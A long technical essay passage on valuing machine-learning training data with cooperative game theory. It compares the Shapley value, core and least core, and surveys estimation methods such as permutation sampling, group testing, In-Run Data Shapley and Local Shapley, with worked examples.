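The two-player game above is convex, which means that a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one within it. In any convex game, the core is non-empty and contains the Shapley value. Suppose the players arrive in some order and each receives its marginal contribution. Each member of a coalition T joins a set that includes all the members of T ahead of it, and possibly others. Because the game is convex, it adds at least as much as it would if only the members of T were arriving. The members of T therefore receive at least v(T) in total, so the division is in the core. The Shapley value averages these divisions over all orders, and an average of core divisions is also in the core.

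In convex games, the Shapley value does not always coincide with the egalitarian core, although Yan and Procaccia state that it does. In the two-player game, the Shapley value is (1, 3) and the egalitarian core is (2, 2).

The claim may come from a different definition of the least core, which leaves out the constraints for N and the empty set and so allows e to be negative. Under that definition, the two-player game has e* = −1 and its least core contains only the Shapley value, (1, 3). But the claim still fails in general. Suppose players 1 and 2 achieve 2 together, all three players achieve 5 and every other coalition achieves nothing. This game is also convex. Its Shapley value is (2, 2, 1), but the egalitarian choice from the least core under this second definition is (1.75, 1.75, 1.5).

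The error has little effect on Yan and Procaccia's main argument, because they expect supervised learning to show diminishing returns, not convexity. They also found that the approximate Shapley values from their data-valuation experiments were not close to the approximate least core, so the choice between the two matters for training data.

### Does the core match how people divide things?

Yan and Procaccia argue for the core partly on behavioural grounds. They cite *An empirical test of cooperative game solution concepts* (1988), in which Williams compared several solutions with data from naturally occurring markets and found more support for the core than for the Shapley value. Yan and Procaccia take such results to suggest that people consider the core fair.

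I think that inference about fairness is too strong. Market prices can follow the core because competition leaves sellers no alternative, whatever they think of the result. Williams also found weaker support for the nucleolus, which is in the core whenever the core is non-empty. The solution with the most support was "equal propensity to disrupt".

Results from laboratory bargaining are more mixed. In *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*, Murnighan and Roth (1980) had 250 male students play the game in which C needs either A or B, and versions of it with more interchangeable players. One player owned a right shoe, the others each owned a left shoe, and a pair sold for 100 points. The core gives the owner of the right shoe all 100 points. In groups of three, the Shapley value gives this player 66.7 points, and players in this role received an average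 of 62.8.

Results approached the core mainly in groups of seven whose members couldn't send messages. The strong player, who owned the right shoe, averaged 95.4 points in those groups, compared with a Shapley value of 85.7. When the players could send messages, the average was 78.8, and the weaker players used many of the messages to try to organise against the strong one. Across all group sizes, only 60 of 500 agreements gave the strong player 99 points or more. The core seems to predict bargaining best when many sellers offer interchangeable goods and cannot coordinate.

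Neutral observers' judgments are a better test of fairness because the observers have nothing to gain. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (De Clippel and Rozen, 2020) describes three musicians who earn $900 as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn $600, and 2 and 3 could earn $400. None can perform alone. The only division in the core is ($500, $300, $100), and the Shapley value is ($400, $300, $200).

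In their main experiment, a mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value, with a weight of about 37 per cent on the Shapley value, described the average choices well. For the musicians, that mixture would be ($337, $300, $263). The core is in the same direction from the equal split as the Shapley value, but twice as far away. The mixture also described 93 per cent of the participants better than the nucleolus or another egalitarian rule did.

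This research doesn't support the Shapley value especially well either. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, D'Eon and Larson (2020) asked about 150 people to divide rewards among three fictional video-game players. Only 11 per cent of the divisions gave nothing to a player who contributed nothing, as the null player axiom requires. The Shapley value and the egalitarian least core both satisfy that axiom, so the result counts against both. D'Eon and Larson note that the core and similar concepts are based on the behaviour of rational players, not on impartial fairness. The behavioural evidence therefore supports the core as a prediction for some markets much more than as an account of what people find fair.

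### Sellers can withdraw, but training points cannot

The better argument for the core is about incentives. Yan and Procaccia say that if data values are to serve as payments in a competitive market, every coalition should receive at least its market value, or its members would do better to leave. The Shapley value does not guarantee this. Harris and colleagues choose the least core for the same reason, as they want to avoid paying groups of creators less than their work could earn without the others.

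Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado question whether this property matters in machine learning. Their main objection is the practical one that data values tend to cluster near zero, with only the extremes clearly different. Training is also random, so a second run can reorder many of the points. They consider such values good enough for finding the best and worst data but not very informative as payments for most points.

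The clustering is partly a matter of scale. Dividing an accuracy of 80 per cent among 200 points gives an average of 0.4 percentage points each, and a small payment can still be correct. The instability is more serious, since a seller could reasonably object to a payment that depends on the random seed. But both problems also affect the Shapley value, so they are reasons to be careful about using any of these methods to pay for individual points, rather than to prefer one method over another.

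A more basic difficulty is that training points cannot leave a coalition on their own, so stability matters only if somebody controls the data and can still withhold them. In the data market that Jia and colleagues were building, each patient would decide whether to submit a record, so it makes sense to treat each record as a seller. If a hospital already owns all the records and wants to find the mislabeled ones, stability doesn't matter because nobody needs an incentive to contribute data.

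When one seller owns many records, the seller should be the player. Treating every record as a player adds constraints for groups that no one has an interest in forming, such as half of one seller's records with a third of another's. These extra constraints can't lower e* and may raise it a lot. If a single company owns the whole training set, the game has one player and e* is zero, even if the records are highly redundant.

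When the core is used to set payments, the utility v(S) should also be the money a group could earn by leaving, which may not be proportional to accuracy. Two hospitals whose data give 40 of the 42 percentage points might be able to sell their own model for nearly the full price, or they might earn nothing if customers only want the most accurate model. Once the buyer has trained the model, withdrawing the data may no longer harm the buyer.

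Even among real sellers, the core protects against only one kind of group action, which is leaving together. In the game where C needs A or B, the core gives A and B nothing, and they cannot gain by leaving because they achieve nothing without C. But if they bargain as a single seller, C needs them as much as they need C, and the egalitarian core gives each side half. Merging also raises their combined Shapley value, but by less, from 1/3 to 1/2. The weaker players in Murnighan and Roth's experiment tried much the same tactic.

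The core may still be useful where nobody can withdraw, but it needs a different justification there. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) offers one by applying the least core to regions of an image. Some regions raise a classifier's score for the correct label when little else is visible but lower it in the complete image. The Shapley value averages over both situations and can give such a region a high value. In the least core, a region can receive at most its leave-one-out value plus e*, so lowering the complete image's score directly limits the region's value.

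The same limit applies to a training point that helps small training sets but harms the full one, though the limit is weak when e* is large. In the earlier example, a point adds 5 to the empty set, 2 on average to a single point and −1 to the other two, so its Shapley value is 2. The core would have to give this point at least 5 and at most −1, so e* must be at least 3. The least core's upper limit for the point, −1 + e*, is therefore at least 2, and the least core can value this harmful point as highly as the Shapley value does.

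## Computing Shapley values for data

The Shapley formula for n training points uses the utility of all 2^n subsets, and each utility requires a trained model. For 20 points that is about a million models, which would take twelve days to train at one second each. For 30 points it would take 34 years. Real training sets are much larger, so researchers either estimate the values from a sample of subsets or choose a utility function that makes the formula faster to compute.

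### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of arrival, so the natural estimate is an average over a random sample of them. Permutation sampling works as follows:

1. Put the training points in a random order.
2. Starting from the empty set, add them one at a time. Train a model after each addition and record how much the score changes.
3. Repeat with new orders, and average the changes recorded for each point.

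The estimates are unbiased, and they sum to v(N) because the changes in every order do. With 1,000 points, one order requires 1,000 trainings, and 100 orders require up to 100,000. At ten seconds each, 100,000 trainings would take more than eleven days.

A hundred orders may not be enough. If a point's marginal contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of one percentage point, its average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If the full training set of 1,000 points gains 42 percentage points over guessing, the average value is 0.042 percentage points, less than half the standard error. The estimates would identify points with unusually large effects but would rank most of the others more or less at random. Halving the error requires four times as many orders.

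Jia and colleagues give a guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, but it is very loose here. For utilities between 0 and 1, sampling 100 orders guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that every estimate is within 46 percentage points of the true value. Reducing that margin to 0.05 percentage points would take about 85 million orders. The actual errors are usually much smaller, because the bound allows for marginal contributions as large as the whole utility and most are tiny.

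In practice, people run the algorithm until the averages settle. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, stop when another 100 samples change the estimates by less than 5 per cent on average. But a settled average can still be inaccurate, because each new order affects it less as the number of orders grows. After 10,000 orders, another hundred make up only about 1 per cent of the average and can hardly change it.

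### Truncation

Accuracy tends to have diminishing returns, so Ghorbani and Zou save computation by cutting each order short. Their algorithm, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley (TMC-Shapley), stops training once the score is within a chosen tolerance of v(N) and records zero for every remaining point in that order. If this happens after 250 of the 1,000 points, 100 orders take 25,000 trainings. The skipped trainings are also the slowest, because they use the most data.

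They set the tolerance by resampling the test set and measuring how much a single model's score varies. They reason that v(S) is estimated from a finite test set, so changes smaller than its noise aren't worth tracking. This is a rule of thumb, because two models scored on the same test examples share much of their noise, and the difference between their scores can therefore be more precise than either score alone. Many small changes can also add up.

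Truncation assigns zero to all remaining points once the score comes close to v(N), even though the score can pass v(N) and keep changing. A harmful point that comes late in an order can therefore get zero instead of a negative value. In the earlier example with the mislabeled point D, v(N) is 36. Suppose the tolerance is 5. In the order A, C, D, B, the score rises to 10 and then to 40, which is close enough to 36 for the algorithm to stop. D gets zero for this order, although it would have lowered the score by 6, and B gets zero, although it would have added 2.

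Ghorbani and Zou compared TMC-Shapley with exact values for a logistic regression on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points and found correlations of 0.984 to 0.995. Those datasets are too small to show much about truncation in realistic cases. In a more relevant test, on synthetic datasets of 100 and 1,000 points, training on only the first quarter of each order gave values with a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the untruncated ones. That is high enough to find the most and least valuable points, but many points changed rank. Some of the disagreement may come from sampling error in the untruncated values.

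### One pass of gradient descent

Most of the computation in permutation sampling goes into training each model from scratch. Many models, including neural networks, learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. For these models, Ghorbani and Zou propose Gradient Shapley, or G-Shapley. It goes through the data once in a random order, updating the model on one point at a time and crediting each point with the change in score after its update. Each order therefore requires only one pass through the data, plus the evaluations.

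The result is a point's value to a different learning algorithm, which sees every example exactly once and usually takes larger steps. The score also depends on the order of the earlier points, so v is no longer strictly a function of a subset.

The agreement between G-Shapley and TMC-Shapley varies a lot. On synthetic data, their correlation was 0.9 to 0.97 for logistic regression and 0.7 to 0.88 for a neural network. It was 0.86 for breast cancer prediction, but only 0.62 for a set of clothing images and 0.57 for a set of flower images, both of which contained deliberately mislabeled examples.

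### Group testing

Permutation sampling uses each marginal contribution to estimate the value of only one point. Jia and colleagues learn more from each training run by using an idea from group testing, in which a laboratory pools many samples so that a single test gives information about all of them.

Their method estimates differences between Shapley values. It repeatedly draws a subset size k with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n−k), picks k of the n training points at random, trains a model on them, and scores the model. For any two points i and j, the score is positive if the subset contains i but not j, negative if it contains j but not i, and zero otherwise. The average of these signed scores, multiplied by 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), estimates the Shapley value of i minus that of j.

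In the original three-point example, sizes 1 and 2 are equally likely, so all six subsets of those sizes are too, and the multiplier is 3. To compare C with A:

- C alone and B with C count for C: 10 + 40 = 50
- A alone and A with B count against C: 10 + 12 = 22
- B alone and A with C don't count

The average over the six subsets is 28/6, and multiplying it by 3 gives 14, the exact difference between C's value of 23.33 and A's value of 9.33. The same calculation gives a difference of zero between A and B. Since the three values must sum to 42, these differences determine all of them.

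Each training run now provides information about many pairs of points at once. Jia and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed for a given worst-case guarantee grows as n(log n)², compared with n² log n for permutation sampling. For 1,000 points, that is about 145 times fewer runs, ignoring constants. The advantage disappears for models that can add one point without retraining from scratch, because permutation sampling then needs only about n log n full training runs.

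A better guarantee does not always mean a smaller error. Permutation sampling averages changes in the score, which are mostly small, while group testing averages whole scores. If most subsets of 1,000 points have a utility near 42 percentage points, 100,000 trainings leave a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points in the difference between two values. Under the earlier assumption about marginal contributions, permutation sampling would leave about 0.14 for the same number of trainings. (Subtracting a typical score from every v(S) before averaging would shrink the group-testing error without changing the expected difference.)

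### Predicting the utility of a subset

Wang, Yang and Jia use the sampled subsets and their measured scores to train a second model that predicts v(S) from a list of which training points are in S. After training on, say, a few thousand subsets, this model can estimate v(S) for millions more with almost no computation. The analyst then runs permutation sampling on the predictions.

This approach replaces sampling error with prediction error. It estimates each marginal contribution as the difference between two predictions, so the prediction errors can easily be larger than the contribution itself. Averaging over more orders won't remove the predictor's systematic errors. The approach works best when v has a simple structure that can be learned from a modest number of subsets.

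The simplest predictor is linear, with one coefficient for each training point. A point's predicted marginal contribution is then the same for every subset, so its coefficient is its Shapley value in the predicted game. But a linear predictor can't represent redundancy or synergy between points, so the coefficients depend on which subsets the analyst samples. For example, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that a linear method called Datamodels gives the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value, if the sampled subsets include each point independently with probability one half.

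### Exact values for nearest neighbours

For nearest-neighbour classification, the exact Shapley values can be computed without sampling or training. For a single validation example, the K points in S closest to it vote on its label, and the utility of S is the share of the K votes that go to the correct label. Training point i is the i-th nearest to the validation example, and rᵢ is 1 if that point has the correct label and 0 otherwise.

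Start with K = 1, so that v(S) is 1 if the nearest member of S has the right label. The farthest point, n, decides the prediction only if it arrives first, which happens in 1/n of orders. Its value is therefore

φₙ = rₙ/n

Jia and colleagues' result about differences gives φᵢ − φᵢ₊₁ as the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {i+1}) over subsets S of the other n−2 points, with every size equally likely. If S contains a point nearer than i, that point determines the prediction in both cases and the difference is zero. Otherwise, the added point determines the prediction, and the difference is rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁.

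That leaves the probability that S contains none of the i−1 nearer points. Drawing S in this way is the same as shuffling the n−2 points together with a marker and taking everything ahead of the marker. S misses the nearer points if the marker comes before all of them. Any of these i items is equally likely to come first, so the probability is 1/i, and

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁)/i

For larger K, a point gets a vote whenever S contains fewer than K nearer points, which has probability min(K, i)/i, and each vote is worth 1/K. The recursion becomes

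φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁)/K × min(K, i)/i

with the same starting value as long as there are at least K points.

Suppose K = 1 and there are three training points whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are right, wrong and right:

- φ₃ = 1/3
- φ₂ = 1/3 + (0 − 1)/2 = −1/6
- φ₁ = −1/6 + (1 − 0)/1 = 5/6

The Shapley values sum to 1, the utility of the full set. The second point lowers utility only in the order 3, 2, 1, when it arrives after the third point has made the prediction correct and before the first point can keep it correct. That is one of six possible orders, so its Shapley value is −1/6. Its leave-one-out value would be zero because the nearest point determines the prediction with or without it.

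Because the Shapley value is linear, the analyst can run the recursion for each validation example and average the results. For 1,000 training points and 1,000 validation examples, this takes a million distance calculations and 1,000 sorts, and the values have no sampling error.

### What a nearest-neighbour stand-in loses

The recursion gives exact values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, but people often use it as a substitute for a neural network's values because it takes less computation. In the nearest-neighbour game, a training point can only affect predictions for inputs close to it, and closeness depends on features chosen in advance, usually taken from an existing network. A neural network trained from scratch learns its own features, so a photograph that helps it recognise fur may improve its predictions for animals that look nothing like the one pictured. The nearest-neighbour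 value leaves out this effect.

Wang and colleagues point out that it's unclear how closely such substitutes approximate the original algorithm or how to interpret the resulting values. Ghorbani and Zou provide some evidence from the 22 British health centres, which they valued for ten cancer prediction tasks with three models. The nearest-neighbour values had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with those from logistic regression, and for one cancer it was −0.17. Their average correlation with the values from random forests, which combine many decision trees, was 0.42.

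Logistic regression and random forests also agreed only moderately with each other, averaging about 0.52. Some of the disagreement should therefore be expected from any change of model, and some may be estimation error. These figures are for whole centres and don't include a neural network, but they give little reason to assume that a nearest-neighbour ranking will carry over to another model.

### In-Run Data Shapley

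Training a large language model even twice can be too expensive, which makes methods based on retraining impractical. Wang and colleagues' In-Run Data Shapley avoids retraining by redefining the game. It values the data points used in each step of a single training run, then adds up each point's values across the steps.

Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch of training points. Every point contributes a gradient, which shows how its loss would change with each of the model's parameters, and the step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the sum of these gradients. In-Run Data Shapley treats each step as a game whose players are the points in the batch. The utility of a subset S is how much the validation loss would fall in that step if the model were updated on S alone. Points outside the batch get a value of zero. By linearity, adding up a point's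 values over all the steps gives its Shapley value in the summed game. The Shapley values of all the points add up to the total drop in validation loss during training.

There are still too many subsets in a batch to try them all, but one step changes the model very little, so a simple approximation works. If g is the gradient of training point z, h the gradient of the validation loss and η the step size, then z's approximate value for the step is

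η × (h · g)

The dot product is positive when the training point pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps on the validation data. This approximation treats the contributions of the points in a batch as simply additive, so it ignores any overlap between them. A second-order version subtracts

(η²/2) × (g · H G)

where G is the sum of the gradients in the batch and H the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss.

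For example, suppose a model has one parameter w, currently 0, and its validation loss is (w − 10)²/2. The batch contains two identical points that would each raise w by 1. The first point added reduces the loss by 9.5, from 50 to 40.5, and the second reduces it by another 8.5, so each has a Shapley value of 9, the average of the two. The first-order formula gives each point 10, and the correction subtracts 1. The result is exact because the loss is quadratic.

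Computing a separate gradient for every training point would slow training considerably. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of neural networks. In a simple layer, a point's gradient is the outer product of two shorter vectors that ordinary training already calculates. The dot product of two gradients therefore equals the product of two shorter dot products, which can be computed without building the full gradients.

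Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the paper, report training speeds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on one graphics processor. Ordinary training handled 76.2 examples per second, training with first-order values 70.5, and training with second-order values 34.4. When every gradient was built separately, the speeds with first- and second-order values fell to 4.2 and 1.8. The paper describes its improvement over separate gradients as more than 30-fold, but these speeds imply 17 to 19 times. The comparison with ordinary training is more important, and computing first-order values reduced that speed by about 7 per cent.

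The largest model in their experiments was Pythia-410M, with 410 million parameters. They also trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens, or word pieces. These models are tiny by current standards, but retraining even one of them on thousands of subsets would have taken a great deal of computation.

### A different quantity

The retraining-based Shapley value measures how much a point would help a learning algorithm on average if training started again with different subsets of the data. The In-Run value measures the point's contribution to one particular model. It is therefore better suited to explaining why a deployed model behaves as it does, and it avoids the noise that comes from retraining with a different random seed.

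In-Run Data Shapley starts each step from the parameters that the full batches have produced so far, not from those that training on the subset S would have produced. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate what the utility in their game measures when they describe it as the total change in loss if training had used only S. Suppose an early example teaches the model something that makes all the later examples more useful. Retraining without that example would show the full effect of removing it, but In-Run Data Shapley credits the later improvements to the later examples.

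The order of training matters for the same reason. If two near-duplicates such as A and B appear in different batches, the first usually reduces the loss more, because the model has already been partly trained on the same content when it reaches the second. Their retraining-based values would be nearly equal, but here the one that happens to come first usually gets more credit, which would be hard to defend to the two suppliers.

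Wang and colleagues checked their approximation against 1,000 sampled permutations in one step of GPT-2's training, with a batch of 16. The typical error of the first-order values was about 0.0003. This tests whether the formula gives the right Shapley values for the step-by-step game, but it doesn't show that those values agree with retraining.

The choice of optimizer is a bigger practical problem. The efficient formulas apply to SGD, but developers typically train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates according to its past gradients. An early version of Wang and colleagues' paper recommended SGD as a stand-in. Ding, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) and found a correlation of only about 0.11 between the SGD-based values and the contributions under Adam, which is too low for the SGD formula to be a usable substitute.

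In-Run Data Shapley also applies in principle to fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset. Because the run starts from the existing model, the values divide only the improvement from fine-tuning and give the original training data no credit. The validation data must be available before training begins, unless the developer saves intermediate copies of the model. TRAK, a method outside the Shapley family, uses several trained models to estimate the influence of training points. Wang and colleagues note that its largest original experiment was fine-tuning BERT-base, a small language model.

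### Local Shapley

Yang and colleagues keep the retraining-based definition and look for subsets that they don't need to train on. In March 2026 they proposed Local Shapley, which assumes that the prediction for a test example depends on only a small part of the training data, called the example's support set. For a decision tree, the support set could be the training points in the same part of the tree as the test example. For a graph neural network, which uses the connections between items to make predictions about them, it could be the items within two links of the test item.

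For each test example, the algorithm gives points outside the support set a value of zero and applies the Shapley formula only to subsets of the support set. A support set of ten points has 1,024 subsets, however large the training set is. Support sets for similar test examples overlap, so the algorithm trains a model on each distinct subset once and reuses it for every training point and test example that needs it. For larger support sets, it samples subsets and reuses them in the same way.

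The savings were large in all four of their main experiments. The table shows millions of trainings until the estimates settled:

| Model and dataset | Permutation sampling | With truncation | Local Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, handwritten digits | 1,126 | 65.1 | 0.9 |
| Decision tree, iris flowers | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 81.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
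| Graph neural network, research papers | 28.2 | 23.8 | 1.7 |

The saving over truncated sampling is the fairer measure, and it ranges from about 2.5 times for the decision tree to 72 times for nearest neighbours. The largest training set had 10,000 handwritten digits and was used with a nearest-neighbour classifier. This is the easiest case because the classifier needs almost no training and is designed to predict from nearby points only. The largest training set for the decision trees had only 500 digits.

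The correlation between the local values and ordinary Shapley estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. It was highest for nearest neighbours, where it rose to 0.90 when the support set grew from 10 to 20 points. Yang and colleagues prove that the error for a point is at most half the total influence that points outside its support set have on its marginal contributions. The factor is one half because an outside point comes before the valued point in only half of the orders.

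The assumption can easily fail, even for nearest neighbours. In the experiments, the support set contained the 2K nearest points, which for K = 1 would be the nearest two. In the earlier example with labels right, wrong and right, restricting the game to those two points gives values of 1, 0 and 0, whereas the exact values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The third point doesn't decide the prediction when all the data are present, but it does in small subsets, which the Shapley value weights heavily. Without the third point, adding the mislabeled point never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so its value is no longer negative.

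For deep neural networks, Yang and colleagues suggest taking the nearest training points in the network's internal representation. They acknowledge that the network's parameters can depend on all the data at once, which makes the approximation worse. A larger support set reduces the error but requires more computation.

### Updating values when the data change

A data market would keep receiving new records and new uses for them, and each addition changes the cooperative game. Yang, Chen and colleagues extended the local approach to this situation in *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (May 2026). They store a table with a row for each training point and a column for each test example or other task, and try to update only the parts that a change affects.

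When a new task arrives, the method averages the columns of existing tasks that use the training data in a similar way. If the model's performance varies smoothly between similar tasks, the error is at most proportional to how different those tasks are. When a new training point arrives, the method recalculates only the columns whose support sets have changed. Yang and colleagues report that adding a task takes milliseconds and that adding a training point takes up to a thousand times less computation than recalculating everything.

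These savings depend on the same assumption as before. Suppose we add a fourth point to the nearest-neighbour example, with the right label but farther away than the other three. The exact values become 3/4, −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so every existing value changes. If the support set contains only the nearest two points, the update doesn't change the old values. Small errors of this kind could accumulate in a market that adds thousands of records without recomputing the values from scratch.

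### Very large numbers of data owners

Large games can be simpler than small ones. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, from July 2026, considers a fixed data owner and adds more and more others, each with a dataset drawn at random from a common population. The analysis assumes that the utility depends smoothly on the distribution of the pooled data. When the owner joins k others, its data make up a share of roughly 1/k of the pool and shift the distribution by about that much. Averaging over all values of k gives an approximate Shapley value of

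(n₁ × c / m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I−1)) / I

Here I is the number of owners, n₁ is the size of this owner's dataset, m is the average size of the others, and c measures whether this owner's data differ from the population in a way that raises or lowers the utility. The sum in the middle grows like log I, so the value shrinks like log I / I, and the remaining error shrinks like 1/I. Once c has been estimated, the formula can be evaluated without using any subsets. The paper proposes using the formula to check other estimators in games that are too large for exact calculation.

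An owner whose data match the population exactly has c = 0, so its leading term is zero however much data it supplies. The average value must be v(N)/I, which is the same size as the neglected error, so the owners' leading terms must roughly cancel. The leading term therefore shows which owners get more or less than an equal share, while the equal share is part of the remainder.

The approximation's error relative to the leading term also shrinks slowly, like 1/log I. The sum in the formula is only about 7.5 for 1,000 owners and 14.4 for a million. The formula is therefore most useful for owners whose data are clearly unusual.

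The analysis also gives a better standard for judging estimators. Jia and colleagues prove that if a learning algorithm is stable enough, so that no single point has much influence, equal division, which gives every point v(N)/n, estimates the Shapley values fairly accurately. The error is small because all the values are small, but the estimate doesn't show which data are better. To be accurate relative to the values themselves, an estimator's error must shrink faster than log I / I. With enough samples, permutation sampling and group testing meet this standard, but equal division fails it for any owner whose c isn't zero.

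## Computing the least core

The linear program for the least core has one constraint for every coalition, and each constraint includes the utility of a model trained on that coalition. With 200 training points there are 2^200 coalitions, or about 1.6 × 10^60, which is too many models to train and too many constraints to store. Practical methods therefore use only a tiny fraction of the constraints.

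### Sampling the constraints

Yan and Procaccia's method has two steps:

1. Draw coalitions at random, train and score a model on each, and solve the linear program with only those constraints and the requirement that the values sum to v(N). The solution includes an estimate ê of e*.
2. Among the divisions that satisfy the sampled constraints with this ê, choose the one with the smallest sum of squared values.

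Leaving out constraints can only make the program easier to satisfy, so ê is never higher than e*. The sample may not include N itself, so the analyst has to add the constraint e ≥ 0, as Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado note.

The program can estimate e* exactly and still lead to poor values. In the original three-point example, suppose the sample consists of {A}, {B} and {A, C}. The program gives ê = 4, which equals e*. It also fixes B's value at 6 and leaves 36 for A and C to share. The second step splits this equally, so the result is (18, 6, 18) instead of the true least core, (6, 6, 30). B and C together receive 24, which is 16 less than their utility.

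The second step can affect the values as much as the first. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, describe a game with two harmful players and four useful ones, who contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14. Each harmful player adds 5 to any coalition, but the four useful players earn a bonus of 60 only when neither harmful player is present. The solver's first answer gave the harmful players 5 and −25, although they are interchangeable. The egalitarian choice gave them −10 each but gave every useful player 17.5. The nucleolus gave the useful players different values of 13.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 21.5.

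Harris and colleagues object that the second step, as usually written, includes all 2^n constraints again, so it is as impossible to write down as the original program. It would also usually have no solution, because ê is usually below e*, and by definition no division satisfies every constraint with a value below e*. Using the sampled constraints in both steps avoids both problems.

### How many coalitions to sample

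Yan and Procaccia prove that a sample on the order of

(n + log(1/Δ)) / δ²

coalitions is enough. With probability at least 1 − Δ, the resulting division satisfies all but a fraction δ of the constraints in the full program. This is their Theorem 1. It refers to the true e*, even though the analyst never learns what e* is, because any constraint that holds with ê also holds with the larger e*. The sample has to grow with n because a division has n adjustable values. With too few constraints, these could fit the sampled coalitions and fail many others.

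For 1,000 training points and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,000/0.0025, or about 400,000 training runs, before multiplying by an unknown constant. At ten seconds each, they would take 46 days. Lowering δ to 0.01 would increase the number of runs to about 10 million. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado note that nobody has examined the constant, and they suspect it depends on the range of the utility function.

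The proof builds on *Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017), which gives similar bounds for games with a non-empty core. Yan and Procaccia drop that assumption and let the analyst choose the sampling distribution. The guarantee then applies to coalitions drawn from the same distribution.

The guarantee's usefulness depends heavily on the choice of distribution. If every coalition is equally likely, more than 99 per cent of the coalitions of 1,000 points have between 450 and 550 members. The guarantee then covers almost none of the small coalitions and is no use for the full set with a few points missing. An analyst who cares about small coalitions can sample more of them. But no distribution limits how large the deficits can be in the remaining fraction δ of coalitions. In the three-point example, the division (18, 6, 18) violates only one of the eight constraints,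 but that coalition's deficit is four times e*.

### The logarithmic bound and its slack

Theorem 1 becomes expensive for large training sets, so Yan and Procaccia's Theorem 2 allows every constraint an extra slack of ε. The required number of samples is then on the order of

τ² × (log n + log(1/Δ)) / (ε²δ²)

where τ is the highest utility of any coalition divided by the lowest utility of any non-empty one. This grows only with the logarithm of n. When the utility is raw accuracy and there are two labels, τ is at most 2.

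Ignoring constants, for 1,000 points with δ, Δ and ε all at 0.05, the formula gives 6.3 million samples, compared with 400,000 from Theorem 1. At this size it gives the smaller number only if ε is above about 0.2, which lets a coalition receive 20 percentage points less than the least core would allow. For a million points, the same settings give 11 million samples instead of 400 million, because the formula grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. But if v measures the gain over guessing, some single examples will have a value of zero, which makes the ratio τ infinite, and the bound then gives no guarantee.

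Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado mainly object that nobody knows how to choose ε or how a given ε affects the ranking of the training points. The average value in a set of 1,000 training points is at most 0.1 percentage points, so even a slack of one percentage point is large by comparison.

Meeting the conditions of Theorem 2 is weak evidence that a set of values is informative, because equal division can meet them too. If every point receives v(N)/n, a coalition of k points receives (k/n)v(N). The duality formula implies that e* is at least the average utility of all coalitions of size k, minus (k/n)v(N). A coalition's deficit can therefore exceed e* by at most the amount by which its utility exceeds the average for its size. Suppose nearly all random halves of a large training set score within one percentage point of their average. Equal division then meets nearly all of their constraints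 with a slack of one percentage point, even though it requires no training and gives no ranking.

### The nucleolus is much harder

The nucleolus would avoid an arbitrary second step, but Yan and Procaccia prove that sampling can't approximate it efficiently in general. They count an approximation as successful if nearly every coalition's deficit is close to its deficit under the nucleolus. Any deterministic algorithm that achieves this for every game and every sampling distribution needs on the order of 2^(n/3) coalitions (Theorem 3), or about 10^20 for 200 points. The least core is easier to approximate because it sets one limit for all the deficits, whereas an approximate nucleolus has to reproduce them individually.

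This is a worst-case result, and some classes of games are easier. Algorithms can find the nucleolus of a convex game in polynomial time, as *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) explains. However, training data are unlikely to form a convex game. In Yan and Procaccia's experiments, even values computed from a sizeable share of the coalitions failed the test for most of the others.

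Small games don't need sampling. Kera and colleagues approximate the nucleolus by replacing the largest deficit with a smooth function of all the deficits:

η × log(the sum of exp(deficit/η) over all coalitions)

For any positive η, exactly one division minimises this function. As η shrinks towards zero, the worst-treated coalitions dominate the sum and the division approaches the nucleolus. For a game with 16 players, the method took 5.4 seconds. A series of linear programs took about 2,150 seconds, excluding the half of its runs that hit a one-hour limit. Neither time includes finding the utilities of all 65,534 coalitions. The method speeds up the optimisation but does not reduce the number of models to train, so it is of little use for more than about 20 training points.

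### Tests of the sampled version

Yan and Procaccia tested Theorem 1 on games small enough to solve exactly. The players were the 10 to 14 input features of three public datasets (congressional votes, breast cancer and wine), and a coalition's utility was the accuracy of a logistic regression trained on only the coalition's features. They sampled a small fraction of the coalitions and solved the reduced program. With the true e*, the solution satisfied nearly all of the constraints in the full program.

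Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado reproduced this almost exactly. They used between 1 and 15 per cent of the constraints and also tried two other performance scores. The fraction of satisfied constraints rose with the sample size for all three scores.

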